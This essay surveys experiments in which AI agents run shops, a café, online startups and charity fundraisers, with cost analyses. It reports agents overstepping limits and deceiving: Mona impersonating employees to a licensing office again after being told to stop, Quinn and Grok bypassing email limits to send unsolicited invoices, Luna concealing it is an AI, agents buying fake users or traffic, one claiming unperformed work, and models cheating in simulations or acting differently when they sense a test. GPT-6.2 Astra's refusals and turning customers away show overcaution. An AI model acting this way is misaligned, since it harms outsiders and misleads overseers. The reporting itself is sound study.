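The simulation probably also makes cheating look more profitable than it is. A real supplier who discovers a lie can stop selling to the shop, and the members of a real cartel can be taken to court. But a real business can also cheat for years without being caught. Either way, GPT-6 Astra's result is encouraging because it shows that a model can earn more than nearly all the others without lying.

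### Models that know it is a test

These suppliers and customers are simulated, and the models often realise this. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". If that is why it cheated, it might treat real people better.

But awareness of a test can also make a model behave better than it otherwise would. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran a quick experiment on a task that tempts models to cheat, adding one line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour. With the line added, the newer Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of attempts, down from 34%. Fable 5.1 changed little, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative, and it covers only one task.

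*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a choice it made. Anthropic did not report whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. Bad conduct in a simulation is therefore a warning about what a model may do, but the model could behave badly more or less often in the real world.

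A model's suspicion that it is being tested may also affect its income. Fable 5.2 came twelfth in Vending-Bench 2 with $9,628, according to 新智元, although it recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customer complaints were exam questions. It placed only small orders, which did not qualify for wholesale prices, and paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks caution explains only part of the poor result, since the model also bargained poorly and had trouble remembering things.

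Claudius gave out too many refunds in the office shop, while the models in the simulation refused them. This difference may be between older and newer models rather than between real and simulated customers, because Sonnet 4.5, which ran the shop in the later part of the second phase, was honest in the simulation too. It turned down collusion there and wrote that integrity mattered more than short-term gains. A fair comparison would need a model like Opus 5 to run a real shop with the same instruction to care only about its bank balance.

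## A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

In April 2026 Andon Labs moved on from vending machines and opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. An agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, manages the shop. Luna received $100,000, a company credit card and an instruction to make a profit. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Andon Labs had signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month.

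Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, found contractors on Yelp and hired staff through job sites. It watches the shop through security cameras and writes to the staff on Slack. The shelves hold books, candles, art prints and games, none with price tags. To buy something, a customer picks up a telephone and talks to Luna. When an SFGate reporter asked for an Olipop, a brand of soda, Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops (quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026).

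Luna also made more expensive mistakes. It failed to schedule staff for the opening day (SFist, 2026) and ordered far too many candles. It charges $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally costs $25, according to the German retail news site etailment.

### Five months of accounts

The most recent figures date from September 2026. After about five months, etailment reports, the shop had taken in about $20,000, and just over $60,000 of the $100,000 was left. Andon Labs also owed Anthropic about $20,000 for running the model, so inference alone cost as much as customers had spent. (SFGate's reporter, who saw the sales on monitors in the shop, wrote that revenue was far behind the cost of the model.)

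The $40,000 fall in the balance almost certainly leaves out some of the shop's costs. If the $20,000 in sales went back into the budget, the shop spent about $60,000 in total. Five months' rent is $37,500. The shop's website lists 56 opening hours a week, and one employee negotiated a wage of $24 an hour, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. Covering those hours with one clerk at that wage would cost about $29,000 over five months. Rent and one clerk would therefore come to about $66,500, which is already more than $60,000 before any spending on stock.

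A rough estimate of the real result looks like this:

| Item | Five months | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | $20,000 | Reported |
| Rent | −$37,500 | 5 × $7,500 |
| Wages | −$29,000 | One clerk, 56 hours a week at $24 |
| Goods sold | −$13,000 | Assumes a profit margin of 35% on goods |
| Inference | −$20,000 | Reported |
| Result | −$79,500 | |

The estimated loss is about twice what the balance suggests, most likely because Andon Labs pays the model bill and part of the rent or wages separately. The estimate leaves out payroll taxes, unsold stock, the cost of fitting out the shop, the time of Andon Labs' own employees and the rest of the lease. Another 31 months of rent at $7,500 a month comes to $232,500, nearly four times the remaining budget.

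The 35% margin comes from Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, in which Luna said it aims for a margin in the mid-30s. Luna's statements are unreliable. Moneywise reports that Luna explained in an NBC interview why it had chosen a particular brand of tea, then emailed to admit that the shop sold no tea. Luna's own figures for one product give a lower margin of 28%, since a tungsten cube that costs the shop $162 sells for $225.

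Luna's forecasts were also too optimistic. In May it estimated monthly revenue at $6,000 to $8,000, but the average over five months was about $4,000. It also calculated that the shop would break even at about $500 a day. That makes $15,000 a month, close to Luna's own estimate of $14,300 in monthly operating costs. But rent and one clerk already account for about $13,300 of the $14,300, so the estimate can include very little stock. Luna seems to have treated nearly every dollar of sales as profit. The correct formula is

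sales needed = fixed costs / margin

which gives $14,300 / 0.35, or about $41,000 a month. With another $4,000 a month for inference, the shop would need about $52,000, or 13 times what it has been selling.

### Mona's café

Andon Labs opened a second business, Andon Café, in Stockholm on 18 April 2026. Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini, manages it. The starting budget was a little over $21,000, according to UNB's *AI agent runs experimental Stockholm café as experts raise concerns*. Mona drew up a list of tasks from the lease, advertised for baristas, interviewed applicants and hired two.

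The café took in 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, which draws on a post that Andon Labs published on 4 May. That is more than $330 a day, compared with about $130 at the shop. Some of the money may have come from two special deals rather than everyday sales. One customer paid $952 in advance for 300 coffees to give away, which the café still had to make, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the total includes both deals, they made up more than a quarter of it.

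By the second week of May, sales had passed $5,700, but less than $5,000 of the budget remained, according to *Meet Mona*, an Associated Press report in Daily Sabah. Much of the money had gone toward setting up. One early task was to pay a $13,000 deposit, and if that came out of the budget, part of the apparent loss may be recoverable. Neither business had become profitable by September, mainly because of rent and wages, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a post by Andon Labs.

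Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. It also bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes, which it intended for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf for customers to see.

Mona also lost money through bad timing. It missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders with a grocery service. One delivery came at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in on his day off to receive it. Mona placed ten orders with one supplier within 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees.

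Some of Mona's mistakes took up other people's time. It often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel an order. It also applied to the police for permission to put seats outside, enclosing a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent it back for revision. The time these people lost was part of running the café, but it doesn't appear in anyone's accounts. The software developer Simon Willison quotes these incidents from Andon Labs' post in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) and objects that suppliers and police officers never agreed to take part. He wants a person to approve any action that affects outsiders.

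### Who signs, employs and answers

The shop's website calls it San Francisco's first "AI-owned" boutique and gives Luna the title of owner, although Luna legally owns nothing and employs nobody. Luna also calls itself the owner. It told Sherwood News that if the employees formed a union, they would bargain with Luna, but it said in the same interview that Andon Labs owns the shop completely.

| Role | San Francisco | Stockholm |
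| --- | --- | --- |
| Tenant | Andon Labs | Andon Labs |
| Permits | Andon Labs obtained them | Mona handled at least some applications |
| Employer | Andon Labs | Andon Labs |
| Bank account | Luna has access; the holder is presumably Andon Labs | Presumably Andon Labs |
| Responsible under labour law | Andon Labs | Andon Labs |

Backlund says in Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* that he and Petersson signed the shop's lease. Petersson writes in *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm* that "we signed a lease" for the café and gave the space to Mona.

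Andon Labs guarantees the employees' pay, so nobody's income depends on an agent's judgement alone. As the employer, it would also have to answer to a labour inspector. According to Spiegel, cited by etailment, the company stepped in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law unless the employees themselves looked out for it. Andon Labs also had to work out what to pay people when Luna cancelled their shifts at short notice. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) reports lower pay for women, which could also bring legal trouble for an employer.

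Each business needed a human or company identity at several points:

- **Leases.** People signed both of them.
- **Permits.** Andon Labs obtained the shop's. In Sweden, many official services require BankID, an electronic identity that belongs to a particular person. The police service for outdoor seating did not, which is how Mona could apply.
- **Money and payroll.** The card, the bank account and the employment contracts all depend on a company that exists in law.
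- **Online accounts.** Luna writes in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business* that it can't create accounts on some websites, even with permission.
- **Alcohol licence.** Mona wrote to the licensing office under an employee's name.

Mona contacted the licensing office under a colleague's name because it reasoned that officials would reply faster to a person. Nothing suggests that the office insisted on hearing from a human. PYMNTS, citing a post by Andon Labs, reports that Mona did this again under a different colleague's name after the company told it to stop. Observer also describes the impersonation, but not the repetition.

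This is the most worrying incident at either business, even though Mona was only trying to get a licence for the café. An agent inside a company knows the employees' names and writes from the company's email system, so requiring a human identity protects little if the recipient accepts a name at the bottom of an email. BankID would have been harder to get around. Andon Labs' order to stop was also a weak control, like the written instructions given to DXRG's trading agents. A check on outgoing emails might have worked better.

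Luna could do part of its hiring without a human front. It interviewed applicants by phone and did not always mention that it was an AI. It told an Andon Labs employee that disclosing this "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants".

### How freely Luna can spend

Luna has more access to money than Claudius had in Anthropic's office, where a person had to make every purchase. Luna writes that it can use the shop's bank account and that it ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards without anyone's approval. It told Sherwood News that an Andon Labs employee approves some financial matters and that large decisions go to a "board" at the company. SFGate's reporter got the impression that people have to approve every decision, which is hard to reconcile with Luna's account. It seems most plausible that people approve the large decisions and Luna makes the small ones on its own.

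If so, Luna could probably pay a dishonest supplier, or an accomplice posing as one, before anyone looked at the invoice. The founders say they monitor every interaction, and they can presumably cancel the card. Luna's directable money is therefore close to zero, but the amount depends on how quickly someone notices a strange payment.

### The first dismissal

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee, possibly the first time an AI manager had done so. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, once causing the shop to open 68 minutes late. The employee had also bought snacks with the company card after Luna withdrew permission, and had left the shop unattended.

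Luna's own staff handbook called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and dismissal after further ones. But Luna had lost track of the handbook and formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals, TechFeed reports. Andon Labs then asked Luna to search its memory for its rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

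So a human employer noticed the problem, started the process and finished it. Andon Labs admits that Luna needed prompting, and Petersson thinks a human boss would have acted much sooner. Luna was then too quick to find a replacement. It recommended someone who had already missed an interview, according to Barmann (2026) in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*.

The employees also describe a weak boss. One told Pirate Wires (2026) that Luna was "a damn near non-entity" and that this was the easiest job he had ever had. In an *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted by Slashdot, a clerk said he felt almost as if he were running the shop himself while an AI kept a checklist. The staff may therefore be partly responsible for the shop's modest success at staying open.

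Petersson worries more about future models. According to Barmann, he told Inc. that developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly. He has also pointed to tests in which ruthless models made more money, though results from the vending simulation were mixed. A stricter manager might have opened the shop on time, but late openings explain little of a loss this large.

### Publicity and the promise of better models

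Newspapers and television stations have covered the shop extensively, and its website advertises the coverage. SFist suggested the most likely customers were tourists interested in AI. Luna acknowledged in April that curiosity brought in some customers, but said only a good shop would bring them back.

Judging by the sales figures, many did not come back. If the shop took in $6,000 a month for its first two months, the low end of Luna's estimate, only $8,000 of the $20,000 came in over the next three, or less than $2,700 a month. When SFGate's reporter visited on a sunny weekday afternoon in September, nobody else was there. Luna would probably have earned less than $20,000 without its fame, and another AI-run shop could expect less attention.

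Barmann also calls the shop a marketing tool for Andon Labs, which earns its money by testing AI models for the companies that develop them. This became more plausible on 14 September, when the company announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand their businesses to agents with access to email, phones and banking. An $80,000 loss could be cheap advertising for Pion. But the benefit would go to Andon Labs, and later AI shopkeepers can't repeat it because it comes from being first.

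Andon Labs gives a different reason for running the businesses. Its announcement, translated in *Andon Labs lance Pion*, presents the shop and the café as a real-world sequel to Vending-Bench, also meant to test whether AI can acquire resources by itself. Both motives can be genuine, and Andon Labs has no obvious reason to exaggerate the losses for advertising.

KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported in April that Luna predicted it would be profitable within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. They plan to keep the shop open for the full three years and give Luna new models as they appear. Results from the vending machines offer some support for this plan. In August 2025 Andon Labs reported that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit despite regular human help, but by the end of that year the best models could run a machine profitably.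 The company also sees management improve at both the shop and the café with each new model.

A vending machine in a client's office, however, has no shop rent or sales staff. A better model could stop overpricing books, put up price tags and order fewer candles. It could also cut costs, and Luna has considered renting out the back room to an embroidery business. But to cover its costs at the current margin, the shop would have to sell more than ten times as much. Many human owners would fail at that too. Since no person is running a similar shop on the same budget, it is hard to tell how much of the loss is due to Luna's decisions.

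## Startups handed to AI agents for one to three days

Andon Labs chose what kind of business Luna and Mona would run before handing over the shop and the café. A founder also has to think of something to sell and find people who want it. An online business can do this without premises or sales staff, which were the two biggest costs for the shop and the café. In the summer of 2026, the research group Bottleneck Labs gave AI agents online businesses to run, first one agent for 24 hours and then seven for 72 hours. None of the agents earned anything from a customer.

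### One app, $350 and 24 hours

Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes the first experiment. An agent named Saul, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, took over GutCheck, an iPhone app in which people with irritable bowel syndrome keep a toilet diary. Saul had full control of a computer, the app's code, an email address, $250 in a bank account and $100 on a virtual payment card.

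After 24 hours, the app had grown from 61 users to 66 but had made no revenue, and Saul had $250.50 left. Bottleneck Labs puts the loss at $447. Of that, $99.50 came out of Saul's balance, and the other $347.50 presumably went to inference.

Saul handled the code well. It reviewed the company's cash, users and subscriptions, found parts of the app to improve and made several useful changes. It then sensibly decided that finding users mattered more, but spent most of the day trying to reach them without success. It could not post on Reddit or on Product Hunt, a site where people announce new products, and login errors kept it from buying ads from Apple and Meta. Its best result came from the founder of a patient support group, who let it promote the app on the group's forum and agreed to post for it when an anti-bot check blocked it.

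As the deadline approached, Saul ordered 50 testers from TestFi, an app-testing service, for $99.50. It set up the order so that the testers had an incentive to pay for GutCheck, so it was buying its own customers. In the last 12 hours, it also changed the app's price six times and finally made it free.

The instructions made fake growth tempting. *GPT-5.6当老板* (褚, 2026) gives the full prompt, which warned that the company would close for good unless revenue and user numbers rose significantly, and that unspent money would count for nothing. The harness also caused part of the failure. For example, Bottleneck Labs had not noticed that the bank's system for issuing virtual cards was broken. But Saul failed to notice that its browser had used up the computer's memory, and lost three of its 24 hours to the resulting crash.

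### Seven agents with $300 each

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes the second experiment, in which the agents had to invent their own businesses. Each had a computer, $300 in a bank account, an email address and an account with Stripe, which processes online payments. They were told to make as much money as possible. The totals below come from Bottleneck Labs, except for the exact inference cost, which comes from etailment's *KI-Agenten* (2026).

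| Item | Seven agents together | How it adds up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bank balance at the start | $2,100.00 | 7 × $300 |
| Bank balance at the end | $1,740.20 | |
| Spent from the accounts | $359.80 | $2,100.00 − $1,740.20 |
| Inference | $2,833.35 | |
| Total cost | $3,193.15 | $359.80 + $2,833.35 |
| Revenue from customers | $0 | Leaves out $5 that one agent paid itself |
| Emails sent | 2,797 | |
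| Unsolicited invoices | $12,431 | $12,350 from Qwen 3.8 and $81 from Grok 4.5 |

Inference cost an average of $405 per agent, 89% of the total, so an agent that had to pay for its own inference would typically have used up its $300 before the 72 hours ended, even if it bought nothing else.

Nearly all the agents also chose to sleep for most of the run. If six of the seven slept for just over half of it, they were idle for at least 216 of the agents' combined 504 hours. Muse 1.2 slept for more than 40 hours at a stretch, and etailment puts its inactivity at over 50 hours, perhaps because that figure includes shorter pauses.

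A few of the other numbers differ between sources. Bottleneck Labs counts 11 authentic visitors to all seven businesses, while etailment reports 48 for GPT-5.6 Sol alone. Bots may account for the difference. Either way, the businesses drew very few visitors.

### From an idea to 50 invoices

Qwen 3.8, under the name Quinn, got from an idea to a working product without much trouble:

1. It decided to sell audits of software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers publish their code, and called the service CodeProbe.
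2. It built the service and wrote free "health reports" on several projects.
3. It emailed the reports to the projects' owners, hoping to sell them a deeper audit.
4. When it reached its email provider's sending limit, it bought a subscription to a second provider and sent 113 more emails, until that provider blocked it as well.
5. It noticed that Stripe emails an invoice to the customer directly, and that this did not count towards its email limits.
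6. It sent 50 invoices, for $49 to $599 each, to strangers who had not ordered anything.

Thirty-two invoices for $49 and 18 for $599 would add up to exactly $12,350, the total billed. In its reasoning, Quinn considered whether sending an uninvited invoice was too aggressive and concluded that it was "a legitimate sales action". Bottleneck Labs stopped the agent and cancelled every invoice after recipients of the emails complained. Quinn's marketing produced only a recommendation on social media, given in exchange for a free audit.

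Grok 4.5 did the same thing with a different product. It built ApplyBoost, a service that rewrites CVs, and emailed job seekers whose addresses it had collected from the forum Hacker News. One of them complained publicly of getting about three messages a day. When Grok reached its email limit, it too switched to Stripe invoices. Muse, which had also built a CV service, ran into spam filters and then ordered 6,000 fake page views from a free trial of a bot-traffic service. GPT-5.6 Sol offered to repair companies' web pages within 48 hours. According to etailment, the model spent $58 on advertising and got one $19 order, which the customer never paid for.

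Revenue alone is a poor measure of business skill in a trial like this, because Quinn would have finished far ahead of the other six if a single recipient had paid $599 without checking. Quinn's method needs very little skill, and a less cautious operator might not have cancelled the invoices.

The email providers' automatic limits stopped Quinn and Grok before Bottleneck Labs did, because Bottleneck Labs learned of the spam from the people who received it. Until then, each agent could spend the rest of its $300 without asking anyone, a freedom Claudius and the trading agents didn't have. However, the sums were too small to matter, and Bottleneck Labs could shut an agent down once it noticed a problem.

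### What three days can and cannot test

The conditions made it hard to earn money. A new email address has no reputation, so spam filters are more likely to block its messages, and a new website takes time to appear in search results. Three hundred dollars buys little advertising. Many human founders would also have earned nothing in three days on this budget, and Bottleneck Labs didn't test human founders for comparison. It also ran each model only once, so we can't rank the models from these results.

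The emails still say something about how badly the agents sold. If each email had a chance p of producing a sale, the chance of no sale from 2,797 emails would be

(1 − p)^2,797

which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.11%, or one sale in 930 emails. That overstates the evidence, because many of the emails went to the same people and others probably never reached an inbox. But sending ten times as many would hardly have made a business.

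Bottleneck Labs chose what to highlight, and fake invoices attract more readers than a quiet failure would. But it also published the full logs of the second experiment, so anyone can check its account. According to etailment, the company regards the misconduct as genuine misalignment and will run future experiments only in simulation. Quinn's reasoning supports that reading, since the agent saw the objection to its invoices and dismissed it. However, the prompt mentioned only money, much like the instructions in the vending simulation, where models also lied and overcharged, though Quinn's invoices went to real people.

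Longer trials have had similar trouble finding customers. The journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI, a start-up with AI agents in most of the jobs, and served as chief executive alongside an agent called Kyle. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the company's app had some users but had made no money by May 2026. One agent claimed a 40% improvement in the app's performance although nobody had worked on it. LinkedIn eventually banned all the agents as bots, after Kyle had gathered over 300 contacts.

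Another contest gives seven agents $100 each and 12 weeks. After the first week, according to *AI Startup Race Week 1*, they had built 764 web pages and written 591 blog posts, 412 of them by Gemini. One agent had 12 users, the others had no users, and none of the seven had any revenue.

### Fifteen businesses that had to advertise

Andon Labs' Make Me a Million-Bench is a similar test with newer models and stricter rules. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), three models each started five businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 per business and 77 hours to make a profit. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours.

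This time customers did buy something, and every sale came through Google's advertisements. Adding up the results that Andon Labs lists for each business gives these losses:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Loss on five businesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $1,013 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128.00 | $1,282 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by doing very little. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, asked for human help 21 times and turned paying customers away. Doing very little helps in a three-day ranking by profit because a business usually has to spend money before it earns any.

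Claude's results are more informative. Its business in same-day funeral programmes took $338 from two orders and lost $503, so it spent $841, or about $420 to win and fill an order worth $169. The main problem was the advertising cost per sale, which is

price of a click / share of clicks that lead to a purchase

Claude turned 1.7% of the clicks it paid for into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640 across Claude's five businesses, slightly less than the $1,711 they spent, assuming the extra orders cost nothing to fill.

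That is close to breaking even, but Andon Labs left out the cost of inference. If each of Claude's five businesses had used as much inference as an agent in Bottleneck Labs' trial, together they would have cost about $2,000 more. Faisal also points out that the holiday season skewed the market.

The agents behaved better than those in Bottleneck Labs' trial, but Gemini twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. The models were newer and the rules stricter, so it is hard to tell which explains the improvement.

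### More code, but not more customers

Human developers who use AI have run into a similar problem. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%, agents that work alongside the developer by 140% and autonomous agents by 180%. But according to MIT Sloan, the 180% increase led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. The paper also found moderately more new apps on four app marketplaces, but no rise in total usage.

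Their explanation is that people remain the weak link in the chain from code to product. They estimate the "elasticity of substitution" between AI and human effort at 0.25, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a lack of the other. In the standard formula for this relationship,

output = (w × A^−3 + (1 − w) × H^−3)^(−1/3)

where A is the coding that AI speeds up, H is the human work around it, w is the weight of coding, and A and H both start at 1. If w is 0.57, a value chosen to fit the study's result, then raising A by 180% raises output by 30%. Raising A without limit would raise output by only 32%, because H has not changed.

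An agent that does every step itself would remove this human bottleneck. It would still need customers, and judging by the marketplace figures, those may be hard to find. If new apps don't increase total usage, they either take users from existing apps or attract very few. An AI founder's rivals can also build quickly, so the ability to build gives it little advantage.

### Turning $100,000 into $1 million

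Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind who now heads Microsoft AI, proposed a business test for AI before agents could seriously attempt one. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (Suleyman, 2023), an AI passes if it can make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from a $100,000 investment. He wanted to measure what an AI can do in the world rather than what it can say. *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that he repeated the idea in January 2026, adding that the AI must make the money legally, a condition that Quinn's invoices show is necessary.

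Growing tenfold in four months, at a steady rate, means growing by

10^(3/120) − 1 = 5.9%

every three days. An agent with $300 would need a profit of about $18 after 72 hours to be on schedule, and a business with $1,000 would need about $59. None of the seven agents or 15 businesses made any profit. Real businesses rarely grow steadily, though, and $100,000 buys months of advertising and a chance to recover from early mistakes, so failing with $300 doesn't prove that a model would fail Suleyman's test. Luna started with the same $100,000 and lost money, but it had to run a physical shop. Even an AI that passed would have started with someone else's $100,000.

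### Companies that do report revenue

A few businesses run largely by AI have real customers. People did important parts of the work in all of them, and most of the figures come from the companies themselves.

Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, bought businesses that already had customers so that it wouldn't have to find its first ones. Its network of agents, called Steve, runs three small digital businesses. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that one has raised its monthly revenue by 127.7% since the purchase, another is 3% below where it started and the third is too new to judge. The 127.7% increase may be small in dollars, since a business with monthly revenue of $1,000 would have grown to only $2,277. A human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. NextView's *Beyond the next word*, written by an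 investor in Skyfall before the purchases, described a plan in which people would also sign the legal paperwork, set up the first systems and file the taxes.

Listen Labs, which sells AI-run interviews for market research, came closer to having an agent invent a business. An intern told an agent to create a viral app and gave it access to the company's interviews. According to Listen Labs' *Our intern built the first zero-person business*, the agent held 2,000 interviews in two weeks, tested 100 concepts and produced StyleFits, a personal stylist with hundreds of paying customers. Access to people probably made the difference, because Saul and Quinn had no comparable way to learn what people wanted. The interviews were also a large subsidy. At an assumed $10 each, they would have cost $20,000, about 67 times the budget of an agent in Bottleneck Labs' second trial.

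Polsia has much more revenue. Its only worker is its founder, Ben Broca, who launched it in December 2025. Mint's *The rise of million-dollar companies with just one employee* reports 10,000 paying customers and expected revenue of $10 million in 2026. AI answers emails, writes code and grants refunds, while Broca makes the decisions. But Indie Hackers' *Growing a fully-autonomus business to a $500k/mo in 3 months* explains that Polsia sells a platform for running companies with AI. Its revenue therefore comes from people who hope to build such companies, and doesn't show whether their companies make money. CzechCrunch's *Nová éra podnikání* reports that Broca also lost money on many customers' accounts because of inference costs and switched to free Chinese models.

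Some founders trust agents with far larger budgets than those in these experiments. The Irish Times' *No employees and prototypes within days* (2026) describes an agent coordinating roughly $500,000 of spending to build an automated biology laboratory, including buying instruments and instructing contractors. The company's two human founders had built two such laboratories before and passed on what they had learned. The agent is spending the company's money on a project the founders chose, which takes different skills from earning money.

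CzechCrunch cites Stripe data showing that the number of one-person companies with over $1 million in yearly revenue has doubled in two years. These are the successes among a very large number of attempts. Kommersant's *Бизнес берут в свои руки* reports that China alone has more than seven million one-person companies that use AI agents, and that a Chinese business incubator found over half of them earn less than $1,000 a month. An agent that used inference as fast as those in Bottleneck Labs' second trial would spend about $4,000 a month on it.

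## Fundraising by AI, from charity campaigns to Truth Terminal

The agents that founded businesses could build a product within hours, but hardly anyone bought it. A charity fundraiser needs only people willing to give, not a product. Raising capital for an investment fund also consists mostly of persuading people to hand over money.

### Four agents and a JustGiving page

AI Digest, a project that explains AI to the public, runs AI Village, an experiment in which several agents, each with its own computer, work towards a shared goal while anyone can watch. Their first goal, in spring 2025, was to choose a charity and raise as much money as they could for it. Four agents worked about two hours a day for 30 days and raised $1,984, according to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*. Of this, $1,481 went to Helen Keller International, which works against malnutrition, and $503 to the Malaria Consortium.

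Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It set up a page on the donation site JustGiving, ran a Twitter account, sent out a press release and answered questions from the public. According to an automatic summary by AI Digest, its most successful posts featured imaginary mosquito executives panicking about donations to malaria prevention. OpenAI's o1 tried to build a reputation on Reddit until the site suspended it as a bot, and GPT-4o paused itself so often that the organisers replaced it. Several agents typed the subject of an email into the field for the recipient's address, and Claude once made up an address for a thank-you email to donors.

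Spectators could write to the agents in a group chat. They pointed out mistakes, such as the invented address, but also got the agents to play Wordle and watch cat videos. Tekofsky (2026) later wrote in *More capable AI, less money raised* that most of the donations came from people following the agents' progress.

Four agents working 60 hours each raised about $8 per agent-hour. Running them cost the organisers around $3,700 a month in inference and infrastructure, nearly twice what the charities received, so a charity that paid those costs itself would have lost money. The organisers wanted to see what the agents could do and never presented this as an efficient way to raise money.

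### Newer models raise a quarter as much

In spring 2026 the Village ran a second campaign with much more capable models, this time for Doctors Without Borders. The agents aimed for $5,000 and raised $510 from 17 donors, according to AI Digest. Their donation page on Every.org, *AI Village Turns 1* (2026), shows $505. The charity's own page there, *Doctors Without Borders/Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF)*, lists 16 supporters for that amount, so the seventeenth donor probably gave $5 elsewhere.

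For weeks the agents thought they were doing better than the year before. They had mistaken $232, a figure on one agent's page, for the 2025 total, and celebrated when they passed it. An organiser then told them the real total was almost $2,000.

Twelve agents took part in the campaign, according to *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders*, a post by one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026). By the last weeks, though, at least five of them were in another chat room, playing a role-playing game. The post also quotes a new order from the organisers: "No unsolicited outreach to humans." The agents had to request approval each time they wanted to contact people on Reddit, GitHub or similar sites. Approvals came slowly, and a software bug lost one day's requests. Such a rule makes sense, as shown by the thousands of emails and the invoices that Bottleneck Labs' agents later sent to strangers, but it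 also kept the campaign from reaching most people who might have given.

The agents therefore advertised mostly to other AIs. On ClawPrint, a blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote all but 190 of the 187,460 comments. On Twitter, GPT-5.4 gained barely 10 followers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had attracted hundreds in 2025. The agents also produced a 29-page campaign website, two videos and two games.

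Other AIs have no money of their own, but some have owners who can donate. One gift came jointly from a Claude agent and its owner, and another came from a donor who had helped Gemini verify its account on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Five of the donors listed on the Every.org page left messages. All five praised the agents or the project, with one writing, "Anything that thinks is my brother," and only two mentioned the charity or the cause. These donors might well have ignored the same appeal from a human fundraiser.

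Tekofsky thinks the total fell from $1,984 to $510 mainly because people were less excited. The public could no longer write in the agents' chat, and agents had become common at work, so a fundraiser run by AI was less novel. The outreach rule probably mattered too. With so many changes at once, the drop is no evidence that the newer models were worse at fundraising.

The agents still needed help from people. GPT-5.4 had assumed it couldn't open a YouTube channel until a spectator called Minuteandone told it that it could. Minuteandone also reported broken links in its videos and objected that the website's thank-you letters felt dishonest because the agents hadn't written them.

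A later post, *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026), assured readers that the agents "never touch the money". Every.org passes donations straight to the charity, so the agents had no money to direct. The fundraiser on its site is in the name of "Claude Opus 46 Model", and Every.org didn't need to be strict about that name because whoever opened the page would never receive any of the donations.

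### Real donations in a controlled experiment

Models look far more skilled in a controlled test. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people, comparing AI with laypeople, champion debaters and professional canvassers. Three of the experiments measured opinions on British political questions. The fourth measured donations:

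1. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a site that pays participants in studies, at about £12 an hour.
2. Software assigned each person at random to a text chat with an AI fundraiser, with one of 18 canvassers, or with an AI that discussed a neutral subject. This last group served as the control.
3. They chatted for about ten minutes. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was human.
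4. Each person then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children.

The researchers compared the AI with canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. They paid the canvassers £140 an hour and offered prizes for the best results. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

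The paper first appeared in June 2026, and a revised version followed in November. These are the extra donations per person, compared with the control group:

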